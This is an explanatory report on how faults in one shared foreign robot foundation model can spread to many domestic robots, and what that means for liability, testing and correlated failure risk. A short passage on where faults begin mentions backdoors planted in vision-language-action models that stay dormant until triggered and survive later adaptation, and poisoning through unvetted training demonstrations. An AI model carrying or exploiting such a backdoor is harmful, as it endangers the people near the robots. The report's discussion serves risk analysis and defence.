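# Liability and oversight when one foreign foundation model drives many domestic robots

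## How one model comes to run in many robots

A foundation model is a large AI model, like those behind chatbots, that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. A robot foundation model turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into a robot's movements. As Parada (2026) points out in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, most robots still repeat narrow sequences that an engineer programmed or that a human operator steers remotely. Skills are also hard to move from one robot body to another. With a foundation model, one firm does the expensive training and many others build on the result.

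Domestic robots here are those built, sold or operated in the country concerned, including household robots. The model supplier trains the model and releases it to others. The robot maker builds the model into a machine and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the business, institution or household that uses the machine. This division of labor complicates liability (the legal duty to compensate for harm), especially when the supplier is abroad. A fault in the model can appear at the same time in seemingly unrelated products, while the firms nearest to an injured person did not train the model and may be unable to inspect it.

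### From an instruction to a movement

In one of Parada's demonstrations a person asks Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American firm Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and sets it down. Several layers of software produce that behavior.

The top layer is a reasoning model. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, uses Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), a vision-language model that takes in images and text and returns text. It breaks the request into steps, hands each step to the layer below, and uses camera images to track whether the step succeeded. It can also call functions that the robot maker wrote. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a demonstration in which the model fetches a snack by calling the navigation and arm functions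 of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

The vision-language-action model, or VLA, sits below it and turns images and instructions into robot movements. According to the model card (the data sheet a developer publishes with a model) for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model takes in text, images and numerical readings of the robot's posture, and outputs robot actions as numbers.

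A low-level controller turns those numbers into motor commands. It is ordinary control software, of a kind robots had long before foundation models. Google DeepMind advises builders to rely on such controllers for balance, force control and planning collision-free movements, and to add safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. A safety layer is hardware or software outside the model that limits or stops the robot's movement. The robot maker usually has to provide it because it depends on the particular machine.

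Suppliers separate reasoning from movement in different ways. GR00T N1.7, from the American chip designer NVIDIA, handles both in one model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training sets). NVIDIA says the model has two parts. The first is a backbone, meaning a pretrained vision-language model from which a developer builds a VLA. It converts images and the instruction into high-level "action tokens", which a second network converts into continuous motion.

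An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its sensors, joints and hands. Adaptation is fitting a model to one embodiment or one task, by further training or by configuration. Suppliers release their models as checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights. Two firms that adapt the same checkpoint both start with everything the model learned, including its mistakes.

### Three forms of supply

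A robot maker can obtain a model as a remote service, as licensed weights that run on the robot, or as open weights, which anyone may download and run. How the model is supplied determines who can change, withdraw or inspect it.

With a remote service, the weights stay with the supplier. The robot sends images and text over the internet and receives an answer. Google supplies its reasoning model this way, through a programming interface, under terms of use that rule out safety-critical work such as healthcare, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The supplier can change or retire the model on its own servers. A robot maker can ask for a named version, such as the preview version listed in Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, but only while Google keeps it running. Outsiders can inspect the model only by sending it inputs and recording the outputs.

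Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is an example of a model that runs on the robot itself. It needs no network connection, so it suits robots in places with poor coverage and tasks that cannot wait for a distant server. Google distributes it only to selected "trusted testers". A model stored on the robot changes only if the robot accepts an update, and the contract determines whether the robot maker can refuse one. The contract also governs inspection, and a firm with the file in its machine may still lack permission or the technical means to examine it. If the supplier ends the license, the right to use the model ends, but copies already in robots will keep working unless the supplier has built in a way to disable them.

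Open weights give the robot maker the most control. It can keep a version for years, retrain it and run any test on it, and the supplier cannot recall the copies. But corrections do not arrive automatically. If the supplier finds a fault and publishes a better checkpoint, each robot maker has to learn of the release, repeat its own adaptation and test the result before its robots in the field improve.

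The supplier of an "open" model also keeps some control over who can download it. According to the download page for NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 2B*, the backbone of GR00T N1.7, users must first provide contact details and accept NVIDIA's own license, and the conditions refer to American export and sanctions law. Sources differ on the license for GR00T itself. Nachez, in *Nvidia in South Korea*, reports that NVIDIA released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard license that permits commercial use without royalties. In *License not Apache 2.0*, hrayo712, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found Apache 2.0 on the project's code page but NVIDIA's own license on the model card, and asked which was right. A firm would need written confirmation of which license applies before building a product on the model.

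One robot can combine these forms, with a planner on a remote server and a VLA on board. Its maker then depends on a supplier for both.

### Who supplies whom

Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026, is the clearest documented case of one model running in several bodies. Parada describes it controlling a five-fingered hand on Apollo 2 and two-fingered grippers on the Franka Duo, a pair of robot arms. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, citing the company's post, reports that a single checkpoint controlled the Franka arms and Apollo 2 with each of two makes of hand. With one make of hand, Apollo 2 picked things up from a shelf with 76.3% accuracy and from the floor with 45.7%. With the other, it screwed in a light bulb 36% of the time. The Franka arms reached 89.6% on precise insertion. All these figures come from Google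 DeepMind, and because the tasks differ, they can't be used to rank the bodies. The variation does suggest that a test on one body is a poor guide to how the same weights will perform in another.

Parada names Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as partners. Agile Robots is German, so the model comes from a foreign company. A year earlier, Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* listed Agility Robotics and the French firm Enchanted Tools among the testers of its robotics models.

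Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced the next version on 10 November, and the product page for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* says it can control robots "of any shape or size". In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reports that the trial took place on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, and that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the trial ran. Accounts of the laboratory tests conflict. Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, gives a success rate of 30% to 100% depending on the task, whereas 凤凰网 gives 30% to 100% as the improvement over an earlier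 baseline.

None of this technology is yet supplied as an ordinary commercial product. The Mercedes-Benz work is a proof of concept. Google DeepMind offers version 2.5 to its robotics partners, and others who want to test its models join a waiting list.

NVIDIA's model, GR00T, is easier to obtain, and its spread is best documented in South Korea. Nachez reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, concluded six agreements in the first days of June 2026, first with the Chinese robot maker Unitree and then with SK Hynix, Naver, Doosan, Hyundai and LG. NVIDIA's *Seoul Purpose* confirms expanded collaborations with the Korean groups. These deals also cover chips, data centers and cars, so their number doesn't show how widely the robot model is used. GMT8 Press' *NVIDIA and LG Group jointly build an AI factory* (2026) reports that LG Electronics will use GR00T and NVIDIA's simulator, Isaac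 Sim, to train its household robot CLOiD. Lilly's *LG Teams With NVIDIA For AI Factory Transformation And GR00T Humanoid* (2026) reports that LG signed a memorandum in August under which it will try out CLOiD at its washing-machine plant in Tennessee and develop a two-legged robot on GR00T. Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA Expands Physical AI Supply Chain* reports that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, uses both GR00T and Isaac Sim in developing the humanoid Atlas. Hyundai wants to build 30,000 of these robots a year by 2028 and to keep more than 25,000 for its own factories and Kia's.

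Using GR00T "in development" could mean that the finished robot runs on it, or that engineers used it along the way and shipped something else. NVIDIA (2026) was similarly ambiguous in March when it described a long list of firms, including ABB, FANUC, KUKA and Figure, as "building on NVIDIA technology", which could mean using a chip or a simulator. The Korean evidence establishes a common supplier, but not that large numbers of Korean robots already run the same weights in daily service.

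GR00T is itself built on another company's model. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) lists the backbone as Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which replaced the Eagle backbone of the previous version. The model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* lists the base model as Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Alibaba. So a Korean manufacturer that adapts GR00T N1.7 is using an American supplier's model that was built on a Chinese one. NVIDIA discloses this, but a hospital or household that buys the finished robot would have to read two model cards to find out.

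### Why firms buy, and why some worry

Robot makers buy a finished model mainly because of what it would cost to train their own. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1.7 on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. A robot maker that starts from a finished model needs far less data. Google DeepMind says *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* can adapt to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples. In the company's tests on a robot from the firm Dexmate, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as engineers added hours of data for each task, while the previous version of the model reached only 33.3%. On SO101, another robot new to the model, the final rate was 53.3%. Those rates are too low for a product, so a robot maker would still have work to do, but it would start well ahead of a firm with no model.

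Yoo (2025), in *Gains in physical AI lift South Korea*, reports warnings from experts that heavy reliance on American technology could threaten South Korea's technological sovereignty in the long run, and that the country needs its own AI and data infrastructure. Open weights only partly reduce this dependence. Nachez compares GR00T with Android, Google's phone operating system, which many manufacturers also use under a permissive license, but finds an important difference in that NVIDIA also sells the chips. GR00T runs at full speed only on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor module, so a firm that owns its copy of the weights may still have only one place to buy the hardware. Korea's own plans do not obviously reduce the dependence. The national "physical AI platforms" that Naver, SK Telecom and Hyundai committed to in July 2026 are joint projects with NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South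 Korea Outlines Its AI Future*.

Nachez also describes limits to NVIDIA's reach, listing Tesla, Figure and Apptronik as firms that develop their own software. But Google DeepMind demonstrates its model on Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot, so a firm that is independent of NVIDIA may still rely on another supplier.

### The chain of firms, and what "foreign" means

Between the model supplier and the deployer there may be an importer, the firm that brings a foreign product onto the domestic market. The importer is easy to identify when a finished robot arrives by ship, but when a domestic robot maker downloads model weights, nothing passes through customs and it is less clear that anyone has imported anything. Another firm may sit upstream of the model supplier, as Alibaba does for GR00T. Knowledge of the model and the robot is divided among these firms. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI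 and robotics* warns prospective testers that the company has not tried its models on every make of robot, while the robot maker knows the machine but did not see how the model was trained.

A model can be foreign because it was developed abroad, belongs to a foreign company, runs on servers in another country or receives updates from one, and any of these can be true without the others. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, an American company's model controlled an American robot in the Hungarian and German plants of a German carmaker. GR00T N1.7 on a Korean robot has an American owner and a partly Chinese origin, but it can run entirely inside Korea, and the robot maker decides when to update it. NVIDIA's reference humanoid for researchers, which NVIDIA expects Unitree to sell from late 2026, combines an American model with a Chinese body, while the United States has moved against Chinese-made robots.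 Ownership matters most to someone who wants to sue, but control of updates matters more to someone who wants to know whether the robot will behave tomorrow as it did today.

### Three robots from one model

In a simple example, three firms in the same country each sell a robot. The first makes a humanoid that fetches things and tidies up for older people at home. The second sells logistics companies a warehouse robot that lifts boxes from shelves. The third makes a wheeled robot that carries medicines and linen around hospitals. None could afford to train a foundation model, so all three adapted the same checkpoint from one foreign supplier, which has no office in the country.

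Each firm recorded some hours of data on its own robot, trained the model further on that data, and designed its own controller and safety layer. The firms do not compete and have no reason to talk to each other. A family, a warehouse manager and a hospital would each see a different brand on their robot and, most likely, no mention of the model's supplier. If the weights were open, the supplier might not know that the hospital robot exists.

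## How a fault in the model reaches the robot's movements

Suppose the checkpoint the three firms share misjudges the position of transparent objects. To injure anyone, this fault has to remain after each firm's further training, alter the movements the VLA outputs in a real room, pass through the controller and safety layer, and cause contact with a person or with something that person needs. Any of these steps can stop the fault, change its form or make it worse.

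### Where faults begin

A model learns to move from recorded demonstrations and copes badly with situations they leave out. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most robot datasets contain only clean, successful runs, so a model gets no examples of recovering from a mistake. Good test scores can hide such gaps. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) added distracting objects to simulated scenes in *LIBERO-Plus*, several models performed almost as well as before. When the researchers moved the target object instead, success dropped sharply, which suggests that the models had learned where the object usually stood rather than what it was.

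Other errors come from the backbone. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compared VLAs built on different backbones and found that a backbone's general ability was a poor guide to how well the finished model controlled a robot. The main bottleneck was the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers. A perception error can quickly lead to a collision. In one case from *InstructVLA* (2025), a pear and a lemon both influenced the model's action, and the robot reached between them and struck the table. In GR00T N1.7, an error of this kind could come from Qwen3-VL, which is made by Alibaba, two firms upstream of the robot maker.

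Someone can also plant a fault deliberately. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that developers adapt VLAs using demonstrations from varied and possibly unvetted sources, which gives outsiders a way to influence training. If the weights are open, a third party could also alter a checkpoint and republish it. A planted fault may stay dormant until a trigger appears, so ordinary tests can miss it.

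An update to the model can introduce a fault into a product that used to work. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes the problem in image classification, where it is most likely when developers add new categories. The model's average score may still rise, so a supplier can truthfully announce an improvement even if the update makes one robot maker's product worse.

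*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately made bad updates by adding random noise to the weights of a robot's skill modules at three points in training. The damaged versions performed 16.0% to 36.4% worse. The researchers scored partial progress because the success rate on a task the robot hardly ever finishes can be zero both before and after the damage. A robot maker that counts only completed tasks could therefore miss a decline. The researchers chose the noise level, so the figures are weak evidence of how bad a real update would be.

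With a remote service, one bad update can reach every product at once, while each robot maker's instructions, functions and safety margins were set for the old version. Switching takes almost no effort. Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* tells developers who use version 1.5 to change the model name in their code, and *Gemini Robotics ER* gives the same advice for the move from 1.6 to ER 2. Robot makers may have little time to retest. According to TechDevNotes' *Gemini API docs updates* (2026), Google's documentation announced on 30 July 2026 that the 1.6 preview would shut down on 31 August. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that Google is also introducing automatic routing for some general-purpose models that it is retiring, so an application could keep running on a model that its developer never tested. Robots that store their own weights receive updates at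 different times, which limits the reach of a bad one.

The remote service can also become unavailable because of an outage, a broken connection or the supplier's decision to withdraw it. A robot that loses its planner halfway through a task may stop safely, but it may also stop while holding a pan of hot water. A lost reply is harder to handle. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a command may have reached the robot even though the confirmation never came back, so sending it again could repeat a physical action. The paper's software records each request, rejects duplicates and blocks further actions while it tries to determine what happened.

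### How far performance falls when the scene changes

Six of the ten open models that Fei and colleagues examined succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The researchers then changed one kind of condition at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting posture, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. *DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 variants in the resulting test set, LIBERO-Plus, and notes that the official rules allow a model to train only on the original demonstrations. *ΔWAM* (2026) ran the test on a world action model, a newer design that predicts both how the scene will change and how the robot should move.

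The table gives success rates in percent. OpenVLA is an open model with 7 billion parameters, and OpenVLA-OFT is a later variant of it.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting posture | Wording | Lighting | Layout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 | Fei and colleagues |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 | Fei and colleagues |
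| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 | Fei and colleagues |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 | *ΔWAM* |

The 2026 model does far better than π0 from an unfamiliar starting posture but worse in a new layout, and it still loses more than a third of its successes when the camera is moved. The best rival in the same comparison reached about 76% with a moved camera. Good performance under one changed condition doesn't predict good performance under another. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost 1.6 points under changed lighting and nothing when the researchers rephrased the instruction, but it fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when they moved the camera. Sensitivity to camera position is a particular problem for a shared model, because every robot maker mounts its cameras in a different place.

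The results for wording overstate how well the robot follows instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they changed the goal within a familiar scene, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. A household robot with this fault could pass many tests and still fetch the wrong bottle from the medicine cabinet.

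In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the scene after the robot had started to move. They ran each of 8,000 cases twice on each of 14 models. The robot's movements were identical in both runs until, in one of them, the target moved, the camera shifted or something else changed. These changes lowered every model's success rate, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. GR00T N1.7 fell from 69.3% to 50.0% overall, and by 45 points in the cases where the target or its destination moved. In a home, this happens when someone slides a cup across the table while the robot is reaching for it.

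### What survives adaptation

For robots, the evidence that adapted models inherit their base model's faults is more limited than common claims about foundation models suggest. Bommasani and colleagues, quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025), wrote that a foundation model's defects "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns similarly about applications that depend on one model.

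LIBERO-Plus comes closest to a direct comparison, with tests of several models in the OpenVLA family. Under changed lighting, the original model succeeded in 4.4% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 85.8%. A camera on the robot's wrist explains some of the gain, but a version without one still succeeded in 68.2%, so the changes in design and training removed much of the weakness. When the robot started in an unfamiliar posture, no version succeeded in more than 43.7% of attempts. The later versions could have inherited this weakness from the original, but it may have another cause, since π0, a separately developed model, succeeded in only 6.6%.

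Unrelated models often have the same weak points. Zhang and colleagues ranked types of event by how much each one reduced a model's success, and the rankings for their 14 models had an average correlation of 0.80. A shared weakness is therefore poor evidence of a shared origin. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the excess overlap researchers find between models' outputs depends on how much overlap they expect from independent models, and with some baselines the excess almost vanishes. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found unstable grasps and repetitive loops in every model tested on a low-cost arm, but the models' ability to recover varied a great deal.

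Adaptation can also create faults. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) found that training a backbone directly on robot movements degraded what it had learned about images. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports that such training makes a model less reliable in cluttered scenes. Three firms that use the same training method could each damage the same ability, and their robots would then share a fault that the supplier's checkpoint did not have.

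Security research gives the clearest sign that a fault can last. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists a 2026 attack, tested in simulation and on a real robot, in which a fault planted in a base VLA persists through later adaptation. The attack's designers meant the fault to last, so an accidental error may fade more easily.

The case is stronger for identical copies of a checkpoint, because failures tend to recur in the same situations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a real robot arm that failed 11 of 19 attempts at a stove task, always on the lid, and 14 of 22 attempts at a cup task, always with the same arrangement of objects. Two robots of the same make, running the same weights and facing the same arrangement, would probably both fail.

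There is almost no direct evidence on whether different robots adapted from one base model share its faults. A proper test would adapt one checkpoint to several robot bodies and compare their failures on each input, which none of these studies did. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites evidence from other kinds of AI that systems with shared pretrained parts tend to fail the same people. It is a sensible working assumption that robots inherit faults from a shared base model, but none of these studies measured how often this happens.

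### From the model's output to contact

A low-level controller can check whether a movement is possible, but usually not whether it is sensible. It will accept a command to reach ten centimeters too far if the arm can get there and the sensors detect nothing in the way.

The same command can also have different effects on different machines. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, explain that two controllers may turn the same output into movements of different speed or size. Even when two robots move their hands the same distance, differences in their grippers or mobile bases change how they touch an object. This may not matter on a simple task, but it can lead to slipping or excessive force on a task that depends on contact.

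Timing can make the error worse. Many VLAs output several movements at once, and the robot may carry out those already in the queue before the model receives a new image. Zhang and colleagues call these stale actions. In their tests, changing how often the models received new images affected the results, but at every setting the models did worse when the scene changed. If someone puts a hand into the robot's path, the remaining movements in the queue are based on an image taken before the hand was there. Only a safety layer that works independently of the model can reliably stop them.

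Some errors have delayed effects. Lin and colleagues trace many cases of objects slipping in transit to a small error of position or angle in the original grasp. A robot that grips an object badly at the worktop may therefore drop it later, over someone's feet. The researchers trained a separate model to detect such errors and supply corrective movements, which raised the performance of three VLAs in simulation by as much as 22.6% on average.

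Corrections from outside the model also carry hazards. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) examined what happens when the instruction changes while the robot is already holding an object. With the model π0.5, making the robot let go and return to its original posture raised successes from 1 to 19 in 50 trials. But the object fell unsupported in 49 of the 50 trials, a hazard that the success rate alone does not show.

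### Tracing a failure to the model, the interface or the body

After an accident, the supplier and the robot maker each have reason to look for the cause in the other's work. Domae and colleagues propose four groups of causes: a misunderstanding of the instruction or the scene, a mismatch between the model's output and the robot's interface, a movement the new robot's body cannot reproduce, and trouble during execution, such as unstable contact. An accident can have causes in more than one group. For example, if the model predicts correctly how an object should move but the gripper slips, the main cause is in execution, though a failure to allow for the new gripper may have contributed.

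*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter rule to 100 simulated household runs, of which 81 failed. It attributed each failure to the earliest error that kept the robot from finishing the task and that the robot did not correct within three further rounds of planning. Errors in handling the object accounted for 53.1% of the failures, errors in moving to a suitable position for 25.9% and errors in planning for 21.0%. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of 30 sampled cases, so the method is fairly repeatable. *Mind2Act World* (2026) uses a similar rule with 21 failure codes, which distinguish wrong decisions from right decisions carried out badly.

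Wang and colleagues then left the VLA unchanged and improved the system around it, adding example plans, a visual memory and corrections to the position of the base and the gripper. The success rate rose from 19% to 47%. A robot maker can evidently compensate for many failures without changing the supplier's weights, which also means that a poorly built surrounding system can cause failures even when the model is sound.

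The November 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues that dealt with lost replies contains a more striking example. They tested general-purpose models rather than VLAs, and the models controlled a robot through software tools. With one set of connecting software, the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 1.90 out of 100 on RoboDojo, a simulated test. With the researchers' own software, it scored 31.39. When they withheld the cameras' calibration data, which the robot maker would supply in a real product, the score dropped to 9.13.

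They also sorted the errors of thirteen models into four categories:

- **Visual understanding:** older Qwen models made basic mistakes, such as taking an upside-down cup for an upright one, in 12.2% to 23.8% of trials. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 3.2%, and the stronger models never did.
- **Spatial grounding:** a model has to pick out the same physical point in two camera views. Even the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose points so inconsistent that the software rejected 31.5% of its requests.
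- **Geometric calculation:** the older Qwen models got 47.3% to 81.8% of their calculations wrong, against 8.2% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and none for GPT-6.1 Sol.
- **Physical reasoning:** the model GLM proposed an unnatural or impossible grasp, and failed to correct it, in 26.2% of the cases examined.

The percentages show that the faults a robot maker should expect depend on which model and version it has bought. They can't be used to rank the categories by seriousness, because they measure different things (trials, requests, calculations).

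Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, ask how much the risk would fall if one disturbance went away. For a disturbance k, they define its contribution as

Δₖ = r(c, s) − r(c without k, s)

where r is the probability of failure, c the set of disturbances present and s the scene and the task. Measuring this directly would mean running the robot again and again with and without each disturbance, so they trained a model to estimate it from the camera image and the instruction. In their simulations OpenVLA failed in 96% of runs with a changed viewpoint and 85% with changed lighting, but in only 43% with fog. For several pairs of disturbances, the method predicted that removing both would help far more than the two separate effects added together, and in such a case it makes little sense to name one of them as the cause.

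On a real robot arm running π0.5, the method attributed much of the predicted risk to near-darkness and little to a distracting object. After the light improved, the predicted risk fell and the robot completed its task. The method covers only the visual disturbances in its training data. It also doesn't determine who is at fault. If a robot fails because its camera is in an unusual position, the fault could lie with the robot maker, which chose the position, or with the supplier, which trained a model that doesn't work with it.

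### One error in three robots

Difficulty perceiving transparent objects is a realistic choice for the shared defect. *TransDex* (2026) explains that these objects are hard for a robot to perceive because they refract and reflect light in complex ways. In *StereoPolicy*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to hang up cups and gave it 20 attempts with each material. With an ordinary camera, it succeeded 12 times with plastic, 10 times with steel and once with glass. With a depth sensor, it failed every time with glass, and the glass cup was missing from the depth data. The researchers' own method, which uses a pair of cameras, succeeded three times with glass. They trained these models for only this task, so the success rates don't carry over to VLAs, but the optical problem is the same.

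In the warehouse, the robot lifts cardboard boxes, which rarely trigger the defect still in its weights. Occasionally a box arrives wrapped in clear film, and the gripper closes before reaching it. A sensor detects that the gripper is empty and the robot tries again, losing a few seconds. A fence keeps workers out of the robot's reach.

The hospital robot moves glass vials from a shelf to a drawer but misses one. The planner then checks a camera image to see whether the task succeeded, and if it has the same weakness as the VLA, it may count a vial that isn't there. Nobody is near the robot when this happens, and the harm comes hours later, when a patient misses a dose. A nurse who counts the vials on arrival would catch the error before it causes harm.

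An older person at home asks the humanoid for tea in a glass. The firm recorded its training data with plastic cups because they don't break when a robot drops them. Its adaptation therefore did not prepare the model to handle glass, and its tests, which used the same cups, went well. The robot's hand arrives slightly off target and tips the glass toward the person. The safety layer limits the arm's speed and force, but the tea spills while the arm is within both limits. If the layer relies on a depth sensor to detect obstacles, the sensor may also miss the glass.

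The family would report a scald to the first firm, and the hospital would report a missing vial to the third. The warehouse would have nothing to report. None of the three firms would have much reason to suspect the checkpoint.

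## How sharing a model changes the size of the risk

Sharing a model changes how accidents cluster, though it need not make any single robot more dangerous. If the home, warehouse and hospital robots had run on three unrelated models, they might have had just as many accidents in total. With a shared model, failures that would have come one at a time over years can happen on a single day, as software faults already have in other connected machines. Engineers call failures correlated when units fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and they speak of a common cause when one event or defect makes several units fail.

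### The same average, a worse bad day

Take N robots, each with the same probability p of failing on a given day, and let X be the number that fail. On average Np robots fail each day, whether or not they share a model. Sharing affects the variance, which measures how widely X spreads around that average:

Var(X) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two robots, from 0 if they fail independently to 1 if they always fail together. Np(1−p) is the variance for independent robots. The bracket accounts for pairs, since each robot can fail along with any of the N−1 others. A large fleet contains so many pairs that even a tiny correlation matters. With 10,000 robots, a ρ of 0.0001 doubles the variance and a ρ of 0.1 multiplies it by about 1,000.

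The variance alone doesn't give the chance of a disastrous day. For that, reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain, it splits a unit's failure rate in two:

λ = (1−β)λ + βλ

λ (lambda) is the rate at which one unit fails. The part (1−β)λ comes from causes that affect only that unit, and βλ comes from events that hit every unit at once. So β (beta) is the share of a unit's failures that have a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen also distinguish the root cause of a failure from the "coupling factor", the common property that exposes several units to it. Their examples of coupling factors include "same software", which would cover a shared checkpoint.

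### Ten thousand robots

Suppose a country has 10,000 robots and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any day, so that one failure a day is expected. If the failures are independent, X very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare and unrelated events. The probability of ten or more failures in a day is then

P(X ≥ 10) = e⁻¹(1/10! + 1/11! + …) ≈ 0.00000011

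or about 1 in 9 million. Even over ten years, the chance of seeing one such day is only about 1 in 2,500.

Now let a tenth of the expected failures come from an event that hits every robot (β = 0.1). The event causes 10,000 failures when it happens, so to contribute 0.1 failures a day on average it must have a daily probability of 0.1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Over the 3,652 days of a decade, the chance that it happens at least once is

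1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁶⁵² ≈ 3.6%

The average is still one failure a day, or about 3,650 over ten years for either fleet. But the fleet with the common cause has a 96.4% chance of avoiding the event for the whole decade. It would then have about 3,290 failures, a tenth fewer than the independent fleet, so anyone judging by experience would think it safer. In the remaining 3.6% of cases, all 10,000 robots fail on the same day.

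### What the result depends on

The result depends heavily on β, the share of failures that have common causes. If β is 1% instead of 10%, the ten-year chance of a total failure drops to about 0.4%. If β is 50%, it rises to about 17%. The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, has a checklist of 37 questions that yields a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that its scores seem arbitrary. The checklist is also meant for duplicated safety equipment, not fleets of robots, so the 10% used here is an illustration rather than an estimate.

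The beta-factor model also assumes that a common event disables every unit, but a bad update might affect only robots with a certain gripper. The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, allows for this. Shocks arrive at random, and each shock disables each unit with a fixed probability. In the table, the average stays at one failure a day and the common share at a tenth, and only the number of robots an event hits changes.

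| Robots hit, on average | Average time between events | Chance of at least one in ten years | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 274 years | 3.6% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 27 years | 31% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 2.7 years | 97% | 0.001 |

With the same average and the same β, the fleet could face either one unlikely catastrophe or a serious incident every few years. It is hard to tell which from the record. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that estimating how often shocks occur requires counting those that caused no failure, and robot makers have little reason to log an update that did no harm.

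A defect in shared weights causes a mass failure on one day only if something triggers it everywhere at once, such as an update, an outage, an attacker's signal or a new bottle that every supermarket starts to sell. Without such a trigger, robots that misjudge glass fail at different times in different homes, when someone hands them a glass.

Without a trigger, the shared defect makes the failure rate uncertain. If a new model has a 90% chance of causing 0.5 failures a day across the fleet and a 10% chance of causing 5.5, the average is again one a day. If many makers each train their own model, the good and bad models roughly balance out, and the country has about 365 failures a year. If they all use the same model, it has either about 180 a year or about 2,000. In the bad case, there are ten or more failures on roughly one day in 18. This slower kind of mass failure may be the more likely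 one for robots, and it is easier to miss because no single day stands out.

### Research on shared algorithms

Most research on shared algorithms concerns hiring and lending. Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a field of identical crops. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even under ordinary conditions.

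In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The theorem assumes that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. It also assumes that the firm hiring second does better when the other firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the human rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would gain by adopting, whatever the other does. But if both firms adopt it, the two people they hire are worse on average than if neither had.

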